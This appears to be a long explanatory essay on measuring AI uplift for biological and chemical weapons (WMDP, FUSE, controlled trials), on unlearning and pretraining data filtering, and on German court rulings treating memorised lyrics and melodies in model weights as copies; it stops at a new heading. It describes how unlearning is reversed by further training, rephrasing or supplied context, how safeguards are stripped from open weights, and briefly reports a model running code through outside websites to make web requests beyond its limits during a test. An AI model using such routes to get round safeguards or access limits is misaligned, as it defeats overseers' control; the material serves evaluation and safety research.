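Model A has memorised a lot, but mostly things that beginners can find in online manuals. Model B searches well and writes the best plans, but beginners struggle to follow them. Model C has memorised less than A and writes worse plans than B, but it asks what the beginner can see and detects when a step has gone wrong. With 100 beginners in each group, each uplift figure would have a standard error of about 7 points, so only C's uplift would be clearly above zero.

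Someone who steals a model's weights can connect the model to a search engine, so a closed-book score is not an upper limit on what they could do with it. The score matters most for information that isn't on the web, and for checking whether removing texts from the training corpus has worked. A model can also score low despite having knowledge that the test fails to elicit.

Tools do more than supply information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools on a test of reading specialised charts, and 86.2% when it could crop the images and run code on them.

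### One set of weights, two products

Testers must also distinguish what a model knows from what a product built on it will answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. If Fable blocks a question that Mythos answers, the difference comes from the safeguards, not the model's knowledge.

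A product's answers can also change without any new training. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because many of them had stopped harmless requests. The product still refused work in areas such as virology and toxicology. An estimate of what Fable 5 knew, based on the number of blocked questions, would have been very different after the change.

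For the 5.1 versions, Anthropic chose between Fable and Mythos for each test, depending on whether it wanted to measure what ordinary users get or what the model can do. Even Mythos refused some of the biology tasks, which would have lowered its scores, so for those Anthropic used results from an earlier "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards against harmful requests. That version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks.

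### Experts' estimates of uplift

In the biology and chemistry tests with human participants, people generally used the helpful-only version of the model with web search and research tools. Anthropic was therefore measuring what the model could do with tools, and did not try to separate what came from the weights from what came from the web.

Experts then rated the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means "no useful information beyond textbooks/simple web search", and 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median rating was 2, which means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The scale uses the internet as its baseline, but the scores are the experts' estimates of what the model added, and these varied widely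 in chemistry.

Mythos 5.1 looked more capable on question tests. It scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test that includes images, where human experts averaged 0.22. Yet no expert who worked with the model has rated it as world-leading. Reviewers found that it made errors of scale, guessed at figures and rarely had new ideas.

Anthropic also runs exercises in which biologists work with the model on a beneficial problem, such as protecting a crop from an engineered disease. With Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results for version 5.2 from two new scenarios, in which 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within the allotted 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days,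 or about 120 hours.

These figures suggest a large gain in speed, but people who have just used a helpful tool may misjudge how they would have managed without it. The quality of the work also matters, and no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The comparison has also moved away from the internet. As MCNAIR points out in a review of the Mythos 5.1 results, Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Its assessment therefore focuses on whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The natural comparison group for that question is a team that includes such an expert.

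### Trials with a control group

A randomised trial measures uplift directly. In early 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published one, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to working with viruses. The researchers randomly assigned each novice access to either the internet alone or both the internet and language models.

In the group with models, 5.2% (four people) completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet-only group. The measured uplift was −1.4 points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points either way, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

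The trial is good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. It also shows why developers often prefer to test written plans or protocols. Hardly anyone finished the real task, so the trial had little chance of detecting an effect even if the model was useful.

Planning exercises on paper don't always show uplift either. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. The study found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

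Later models have done better. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives average scores in a virology trial that range from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for "agentic Mythos Preview". This large gap of 0.41 measures uplift as defined here only if the control group could use the internet and the higher score belongs to people working with the model. If the model worked alone, 0.68 measures its tool-assisted performance.

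### What WMDP can show

Trials are slow and expensive, so researchers often rely on multiple-choice questions. The best-known set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as nearly 4,000 questions that test capabilities in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, and they cover knowledge that someone with dangerous aims would probably need but leave out the most dangerous information.

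Models rarely refuse to answer WMDP's questions because the questions are harmless. When a model does refuse, researchers who can see its token probabilities can still score it by treating the most probable first token among A, B, C and D as its answer. WMDP is therefore a reasonable measure of a model's closed-book knowledge, separate from its willingness to share that knowledge.

A high score shows that the model can recognise many correct answers, but not that it could produce them unprompted, put them together into a workable plan or help a novice whose experiment has failed. A low score suggests that the weights hold little of this background knowledge, but a system with search could still look it up.

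Guessing also inflates the score. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses at random among four options for the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 44% would then mean it knows about 25% of the answers. Partial knowledge lets a model rule out some options, so even the corrected figure may be too high.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply a model's accuracy on WMDP by the rate at which it complies with a separate set of openly harmful requests. A model with 70% accuracy that complies with 10% of requests would score 0.07. If someone removed its safeguards and it then complied with 90%, it would score 0.63 with the same knowledge. They found that the gap between these two scores grows with model size, which matters for models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Multiplying the two rates is crude, though, because a model might refuse exactly those requests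 for which its knowledge would be most useful.

### FUSE and its three scores

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, published in September, keep the scores apart. They tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology at three stages, because a score from any one stage can mislead:

| Stage | Test | Why the score is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3,773 multiple-choice questions | A model may know hazardous facts and refuse to share them |
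| Defence | 298 conversations in which a program keeps pressing for help over five rounds | A model may refuse most requests but give detailed help with a few |
| Harm | 200 open questions, with a score for how usable each answer is | The score covers only the answers a model gave, not how often it gave them |

Jin and colleagues estimate knowledge with a formula that takes account of guessing and of how hard each question is. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

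$$P = 0.25 + \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

The probability of a correct answer is 62.5% when the model's ability exactly matches the question's difficulty, and it falls to 25%, the rate for guessing, when the question is much too hard.

The three scores did not always rise and fall together. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same knowledge score, but Opus 4 scored 89.9 out of 100 for defence and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60.2. Models that were better at refusing did not give less usable answers when they complied.

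For the harm stage, Jin and colleagues also calculate an expected harm score, which is the share of questions a model answers multiplied by the average severity of its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to answer 23% of the questions, and its answers averaged 75.67 out of 100, so its expected harm score was 0.77 × 75.67, or about 58.3. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every question and had an expected harm score of 69.6, which makes Opus 4.5 look safer.

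But Opus 4.5 explicitly refused only 3.5% of the questions. For another 19.5%, the service returned nothing, probably because a filter outside the model had blocked the reply. If the missing replies would have been as severe as the others, the expected harm rises to 73.0, above GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The lower figure describes the product as users encountered it, while 73.0 is closer to what the model might do without the filter.

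Such filtering affected the defence scores even more. Opus 4.5 returned nothing in 78.5% of conversation turns, and Jin and colleagues scored each empty turn as a near-perfect refusal. This gave it a defence score of 99.6, which would fall to 28.8 if conversations in which every turn was empty scored zero. The score for the weights alone could lie anywhere between those two figures.

The knowledge scores may have the same problem, because an empty reply counts as a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 got 78.4% of the biology questions right, compared with 84.7% for the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may know less biology, but a stricter filter could also explain the lower score.

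The content of the tests also limits what the scores mean. Only 304 of the knowledge questions are about specific hazards, and the rest are general science. Of the harm questions, 84 come from a benchmark on laboratory safety, so a model that answers most of them isn't necessarily behaving badly. On a sample of 50 answers, the automated judge also rated harm 18.4 points higher on average than three human experts did, though it ranked the answers in a broadly similar order. Jin and colleagues therefore use their results to compare models rather than to measure how dangerous any one of them is.

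### When the test is in the training corpus

A closed-book test uses a few questions to estimate how much a model knows about a subject. This works only if the model hasn't already seen the questions with their answers. If it has, which researchers call contamination, it may do well without knowing much else about the subject. Learning the same facts from a textbook isn't contamination, because the model will also do well on new questions about them.

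If a model would get 40% of the questions right without memorising any answers, but has memorised the answers to a tenth of them, it will score 0.9 × 40% + 10%, or 46%. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, this error makes the model look more knowledgeable than it is. It can also distort a trend. Jin and colleagues report that knowledge rose over time within every family of models, but one of the public question sets they used appeared in June 2024, and the three models released before then have the three lowest scores. Newer models may know more, but some may also have trained on the questions. Jin and colleagues did not check for this, and outsiders can't without the training corpora.

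New questions help only if they are newer than the training data. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 49 mathematics problems drawn from the abstracts of research papers posted in June 2026. The model scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them. But its training data also runs to June 2026, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may include some of the abstracts. Such abstracts often state the answer, so the score without tools could partly reflect recall.

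### When the test is on the web

A system with search can find the answers during the test. Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI named this search-time contamination in August 2025. They tested search agents on three widely used benchmarks. For about 3% of questions, the agents came across a copy of the test with its answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. When Han's team blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. That would change the score on the whole test by only about half a point, but many other sites also discuss benchmark questions.

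When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with search on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam, both in search results and when the model opened pages. It also limited the model to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. In earlier tests, a model able to open any address could run its own code through outside websites and so make any web request. Another Claude model then reviewed the transcripts for answers taken from pages about the exam, and Anthropic marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

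Finding information is part of what a tool-assisted test measures, so an answer the model finds on the web can count. It should count if the model reads the relevant fact in a scientific article, because a real user's chatbot could do the same. But the result is misleading if the model finds the test's answer key, because nobody will have published a key to the user's own problem. Blocking every page that contains the answer would remove useful articles along with answer keys, and would make the system look less capable than it is.

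### Does public information count against a model?

A common argument is that a model shouldn't count as dangerous for repeating what anyone can find in a library or on the web. The information would still be available if the model were withheld, and restricting the model would burden the many students and doctors who have good reasons to ask. The human ratings in *FUSE* give this argument some support. The harm score includes up to 25 points for how far an answer goes beyond public sources, and the three experts' averages on this part were only 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8. They also agreed least on this part, so even specialists find it hard to judge how much of an answer is already public.

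The reply is that finding, selecting and explaining information is itself a capability. A novice may not know which words to search for, which of two conflicting papers to believe or which step matters most. A model that sorts this out may help a great deal even if it contains no secret information. Anthropic's scale reflects this view, since a model can score 1 for a basic synthesis of published work and 2 for saving an expert time.

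Selection can also go wrong. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave overoptimistic plans. It corrected them readily when challenged, but users without the expertise to challenge it tended to keep the errors. A novice might therefore gain less from the model than an expert would, or even do worse than with a good textbook.

Measuring uplift handles both sides of this argument reasonably well, and it doesn't require evaluators to decide whether a particular sentence came from the weights or from a web page. The internet-only group already has the public information, so a model gets no credit for repeating it. The difference between the groups grows if the model's selection and explanation help people succeed, and shrinks if its errors mislead them.

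It is hard to decide what "the internet" should include. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task with ordinary websites, and 40% succeed with any one of five similar chatbots. If the internet-only group may use the other four chatbots, each chatbot has an uplift of zero, although the five together have doubled the success rate. Removing any one chatbot would make no difference, just as removing one of fifty documents that state the same fact would make no difference.

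The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this by measuring how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. This fixed baseline captures the combined effect of AI, but it gives a poor estimate of what withholding one model would achieve once people can use similar ones elsewhere. A government deciding whether to regulate the whole industry would therefore want the 2021 comparison, while a company deciding whether to release one more model would need to know what people can already do with the others.

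## What has to be true for a model to have unlearned something?

A developer that finds dangerous knowledge in a finished model may try to take it out again. Developers also receive requests to delete a person's data, or a text they had no licence to use. Researchers call all of this work unlearning, and the statement that a model has unlearned something can mean any of three things:

- The influence of certain training data is gone, so the model is as it would have been without them.
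- The knowledge is gone, so nobody can recover it from the weights.
- The output no longer appears when people use the model.

One of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose a developer trains a model on a collection of worked mathematics problems it had no right to use, and later makes the model refuse to answer any of them. The model may still solve other problems with methods it learned from the collection. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) give a similar example in *Position* and argue that "unlearning" should refer only to removing the influence of specified data. Other researchers will probably keep using the word more broadly, so readers have to work out which claim a paper is making.

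### Comparison with a retrained model

The claim about influence has a formal standard. Let Θ′ be the model after unlearning, and Θ_R a model trained from scratch on everything except the unwanted data. Because training is partly random, unlearning counts as exact if Θ′ and Θ_R have the same probability of turning out in any given way. An approximate version allows small differences. For every set S of possible models, it requires

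$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[\Theta_R \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\Theta' \in S] + \delta$$

Suppose the company that makes the kettle wants its manual removed, and S is the set of models that answer "three years" to a question about the warranty. Let ε be 0.1 and δ be 0.01. If retraining would produce such a model 20% of the time, unlearning must produce one between about 17% and 23% of the time. The standard requires only that the two probabilities be close, so the answer doesn't have to become rare.

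The only known exact unlearning method for neural networks is to retrain all or part of the model, according to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024). Retraining only part of it works only if the developer prepared by keeping the effects of different data separate, much as FlexOlmo does with its removable experts. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers can't do this retroactively for an existing model such as Llama 3 405B.

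Even perfect retraining can compromise privacy. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, someone who controls only a few data points can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting deletions and observing what changes.

### Why the fact can survive

Suppose the developer deletes the kettle manual and retrains the model from scratch. The corpus still contains a review by a customer who bought the kettle in May 2022 and got a free replacement in April 2025, a month before the warranty ran out. The new model may well answer that the warranty lasts three years, since models can sometimes infer a fact that no single document states. It would then still know the warranty period even though the manual no longer influences it. A model that had lost this answer would fail the formal standard, because it would differ from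 the retrained one.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found that even exact wording can survive deletion from the training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages and trained new models from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Many of these had near-duplicates in the corpus or shared shorter stretches of text with other documents, and some were simple patterns such as counting. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

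The developer could delete more, but it is hard to know where to stop. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because those pictures included people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to remove everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue to be sure that a model cannot draw Spiderman.

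### What the benchmarks measure

Most studies of unlearning don't retrain a large model for comparison, because it costs too much. Yoon and colleagues compared four common benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Probabilities of right and wrong answers about invented authors | Yes, though several later studies left it out |
| MUSE | Six things, including recitation, question answering and signs that a text was in the training data | For signs of training data, but not for recitation or question answering |
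| RWKU | Whether real-world facts still come out under varied and hostile questioning | No |
| WMDP | Accuracy on questions related to hazardous subjects | No |

A lower score can be misleading unless it is compared with the score of a model retrained without the data. The retrained model would still get some answers partly right, from general knowledge or by guessing. A model that refuses every question scores zero and so appears to have unlearned more, although it is less like the retrained model. A low WMDP score can be good evidence that a capability is harder to reach, but it doesn't measure the influence of any particular document.

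### Retraining on some facts to find others

Approximate methods start from the finished model and adjust its weights. One of the simplest, gradient difference, trains on

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, while the second term protects everything else. α sets the balance between them. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's hidden states towards a random direction whenever it processes text on the unwanted subject. Both methods make the model do badly on questions about the subject, but it may still store the knowledge and just be unable to access it.

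Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained in that world would have different weights. If unlearning really removes the date, nobody should be able to tell from the weights afterwards which of the two years was correct. In the language of information theory, the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the answer Y should share no information:

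$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They chose facts that don't imply one another, such as the dates of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked it about the remaining fifth. Learning the date of one event can't teach a model the date of an unrelated one, so if the model can again answer correctly about the remaining fifth, its weights must still have held those facts after unlearning.

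Deeb and Roger found that training a model on some of the facts it had supposedly unlearned brought back most of the others. They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the remaining facts by the original model's accuracy after the same extra training. The result was at least 88% for every method that left the model's other knowledge largely intact. This slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions had four options and guessing gives 25%. If the original model scored 70%, an 88% recovery would be a score of 61.6%, which is still about 81% of the original's lead over guessing. Much stronger unlearning ruined the model's other knowledge without preventing the recovery.

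Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect knowledge they had hidden. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the birthdays still had to be in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35%, but after they trained the model on some of the birthdays, it got 83% of the others right.

The results were different when the researchers taught a model invented birthdays in the ordinary way and applied unlearning to all its layers. Two of the three methods then kept recovery below 35%, so the model did little better than guessing. Facts learned in a short period of extra training may be easier to remove than facts from the original training. Benchmarks that rely on invented facts, such as TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for real facts.

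### Methods that resist the test

Newer methods do much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why the older ones fail. Hidden states vary a lot in a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly in a great many others. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the shared directions, and training on any similar text changes them back. In a simplified model, the share of the change that further training reverses along direction k is about

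$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

where σ_k is how widely the hidden states vary in that direction, T is the amount of further training and c is a constant. If the exponent is −3 for one direction, training reverses 95% of the change. In a direction with a tenth of the spread the exponent is −0.03, and training reverses only 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore make unlearning act on the directions with little spread. They combined this with a related technique that Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang published in 2025, and with a method called MLP Breaking, which disrupts the output of the feed-forward layers. Running Deeb and Roger's test on Llama 3.1 8B gave these accuracies on WMDP questions:

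| Method | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: after further training | Cybersecurity: after unlearning | Cybersecurity: after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0% | – | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, with Sondej and Yang's technique | 22.1% | 29.7% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| The same, with Xiao and colleagues' technique added | 22.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

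The last row is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge, but the facts could still be in the model. Deeb and Roger warn that their test could miss facts that a method hides separately in different parts of the model, because restoring some would not restore the others. Xiao and colleagues change the directions that they think hold details of individual texts, which might hide facts in this way. They also leave for later work whether the facts would reappear under hostile prompts or when someone rounds the weights to save memory. Earlier studies recovered supposedly unlearned material in both ways, and sometimes just by rephrasing or translating a question.

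Two other studies compare recovery with a model retrained without the removed material. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models unlearned by common methods quickly regained the material when trained on it again. The proposed method slowed this recovery but did not match retraining. *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) reports that one of its methods stayed close to the retrained model throughout further training on a tenth of the removed material. The gap between unlearning and retraining is therefore narrowing, at least on this kind of test.

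### Never having learned

A developer can avoid the problem of removal by filtering the training corpus beforehand. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 relevant documents. If a document contains fewer than two of the terms, it stays in the corpus. About 92% of documents pass at this stage.
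2. A small classifier reads the rest and discards those that seem to be about the unwanted subject.

The complete filter used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. But the researchers used the classifier only for the last phase of training, and only in one version of the filter. In the main phase, both versions discarded every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of all documents.

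They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and measured the effect of filtering with WMDP's biology questions. A model could score 46% on these by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On multiple choice, they scored lower than an unfiltered model, as intended, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's hidden states on harmful text. Filtering did not visibly damage unrelated abilities.

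The filtered models' ignorance was also much harder to reverse. It largely persisted through further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the subject.

The filtered models did much better when given the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them well with the relevant abstract in the context. The researchers designed the questions to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the result shows that the models could read the answer, not that they could plan an experiment from many papers. Models with circuit breaking mostly failed even with the abstract in the context, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each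 other. No combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

Filtering automatically meets the formal standard for the discarded documents, because the filtered model is the same model that retraining without them would produce. The model may still have the knowledge, since a filter can miss documents and a model can infer things from those that remain. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work better for precise scientific knowledge than for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

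### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Discarding a whole document because of one paragraph wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter only the tokens that a classifier flags as belonging to the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve knowledge of a neighbouring one, biology. One version keeps the flagged tokens in the model's input but leaves them out of the training loss, as is done with looked-up values in limited-memory models. The other also replaces each flagged token in the input with a blank marker, so the model never sees it.

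The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens harmed the models' ability in biology less than removing whole documents did, and the difference grew with model size. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30.

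The figure of 7,000 favors the method, because the method acts directly on the loss used to calculate it. Exam questions are a fairer test. On two sets of medical exam questions, the models trained on filtered data scored close to chance, whether the filter removed tokens or documents. Removing tokens lowered biology scores slightly compared with no filtering, but no more than removing documents did. It did not affect scores in subjects further from medicine.

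Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with RMU by measuring how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. At the largest size, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much as the RMU model, while the model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much. Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions without refusing others. With document filtering, the model refused general questions almost as often as medical ones.

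All this depends on a good classifier, because even a small rise in its error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it somewhat impairs everything else the model learns. The largest model is also tiny by current standards, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a much larger one might learn the subject from the few passages that slip through, or from examples in its context.

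### Putting the information back

The results with the abstracts illustrate a general argument against relying on unlearning to control what a model can be used for. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer who perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model so that it can't reason about tigers. The model still knows what cats are and what "big" and "striped" mean, so a user can reintroduce the concept by defining a tiger as a big striped cat. Removing "striped" as well would damage the model's knowledge of zebras. A search tool can also reintroduce the concept by fetching a page about tigers. Shumailov and colleagues call this reintroduction "ununlearning" and conclude that developers will need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, however good unlearning becomes.

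Bogen and colleagues agree, and add that such filters complicate the idea of removal. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the developer may delete the character from the image generator but then store information about him in another part of the same product.

The argument doesn't apply to every use of unlearning. If someone objects that a developer used her data without consent, removing the data's influence resolves the objection, even if a user could later paste the same data into the model's context. Shumailov and colleagues explicitly leave privacy aside for this reason.

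For dangerous knowledge, the main reply is that making misuse harder is worthwhile even if misuse remains possible. To explain a removed concept to the model, such as what a tiger is, a user must already know it. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find harmful information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. Someone who wants to train the knowledge back in needs good material, and even the fairly harmless WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to create. Filtering may also help the people who monitor a product. Rathi and Radford suggest that an advanced model without the knowledge would have to work through the subject at length in its written reasoning, which would give a monitor more to detect.

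This reply is persuasive when a user lacks information, but weaker when he has the information and doesn't understand it. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who already has a dangerous recipe and needs help with the parts he can't follow. A filtered model with good general chemistry might provide that help. The need for retraining is also a weak barrier for models that anyone can download, because one person could retrain the model and share the weights with everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues admit they don't know how good the training material would have to be.

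### What a claim should specify

Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers say whether a method is meant to remove information or to make it harder to reach. Anyone claiming that a model has unlearned something also has to specify whether the claim concerns the weights or the whole system. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, separates methods that change the weights from those that act while the model answers. The latter may hide the output but leave the stored information intact. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filters, and the developer can later loosen those filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology safeguards.

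A score also needs a comparison. Doing worse than before unlearning, doing no better than guessing, and doing the same as a model that never had the data are very different results. Failing to answer direct questions is much weaker evidence of unlearning than still failing after rewording, hostile prompts and further training on related facts. If the model learned the facts in its original training, the test should use facts learned that way, and researchers should report how much further training the model went through without recovering them.

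Finally, the claim should include what happens with retrieval. For the kettle, an honest claim might read: "We changed the weights and did not retrain from scratch. Without search, the model now guesses the warranty's length, and further training on our other products' warranties did not restore the answer. With search, it finds the manual and answers correctly."

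## Is a trained model a copy of what it was trained on, in law?

If a model's weights count as a copy of a text, a developer that cannot reliably remove the text from them has a legal problem, because copyright gives authors control over reproductions of their work. Developers make ordinary copies when they download texts and assemble a training corpus, and defendants in the American cases concede this. The dispute is over whether the finished weights are also a copy.

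The question matters partly because training and use often happen in different countries. A developer may train a model where the law allows it, or where a foreign court has no power to judge the training, and then run the weights in another country. If the weights are a copy of the training data, the developer also has a copy in the second country, and a court there could order it to stop using them. The copy may still be legal if the copyright owner licensed it or a legal exception permits it.

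According to *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), courts and litigants paid little attention to whether a trained model is itself a copy of its training data until November 2025. That month, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers within a week of each other.

### Lyrics and melodies in Munich

GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that the Munich Regional Court I largely ruled in GEMA's favour, on both the memorisation of the lyrics in the model and their appearance in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had argued that its models reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole and do not store particular texts.

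EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", so the Munich court did not think it mattered that the lyrics existed in the model only as probabilities. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage in which the probabilities of the memorised tokens are "often close to 100%". If every token in a 50-token verse had a probability of 99%, the model would produce the whole verse about 60% of the time. OpenAI has appealed, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

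On 31 July 2026 the same judges extended this reasoning to music. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose product turns short prompts into songs, over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Conventus Law's summary, GEMA's prompts contained the lyrics, the title and a style, but not the melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno produced songs with recognisably the same melodies as the originals. The same words could have been set to an entirely different tune, so the court concluded that the tunes came from the model.

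Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA had claimed only that the model stored six works, and that research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data. The court was right, because weights that can hold only a tiny share of the corpus still have room for thousands of books, and a hit song that appears in the corpus many times may be memorised more fully than the average work.

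Suno also objected that a copy needs a stable place in storage from which someone can retrieve it repeatedly. The court compared the model to a progressive JPEG, whose information is scattered through the file, and to an MP3, which discards detail that listeners can't hear. It held that at least part of a work's content had to be taken over into the weights, and that this was enough. In the earlier OpenAI case, it had described the lyrics as taken over "completely", so the court required less in the Suno case.

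These comparisons work well for scattered and incomplete storage, but less well for the randomness of a model's output. A JPEG gives the same picture every time someone opens it, whereas GEMA entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times to get its results. The court held that the law does not require a copy to give the same result every time.

The court also rejected Suno's complaint that GEMA had provoked the matches, reasoning that repeating a prompt changes neither the weights nor the probabilities. That is true, but more attempts also make at least one accidental match more likely. If unrelated songs matched by accident once in 1,000 attempts, 176 attempts would produce at least one match about 16% of the time. The accident rate for a whole recognisable melody is presumably far lower, so the court was probably right about where the tunes came from. GEMA would have had better evidence if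 it had used the same kind of prompt for songs written after the model's training as a control, much as Cooper and colleagues compared old Wikipedia passages with new ones. The court refused to appoint an expert because Suno had neither engaged with the studies in evidence nor offered another explanation.

### Does an exception cover the copy?

EU law permits copying for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". In both cases the Munich court held that this exception does not cover memorised works. In its view, learning patterns from works counts as analysis, but memorising them incorporates the works themselves into the model. The court also declined to extend the exception because authors receive no payment under it.

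In the Suno case, the court went much further. It said that if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Large models generally memorise some of their training data, so this would leave very little of the exception, even though the same court had just found that it applies to generative AI in principle.

The court ordered Suno to stop storing the six works as parameters or other data structures inside the model, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. A filter that blocks matching songs would not satisfy this part of the order, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Suno could retrain the model without the songs or try an unlearning method, but someone would have to decide what evidence shows that the songs are gone. Moving the weights out of Germany might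 end the storage there, but the court also prohibited Suno from offering the model in Germany. The judgment is not final.

### Photographs in London

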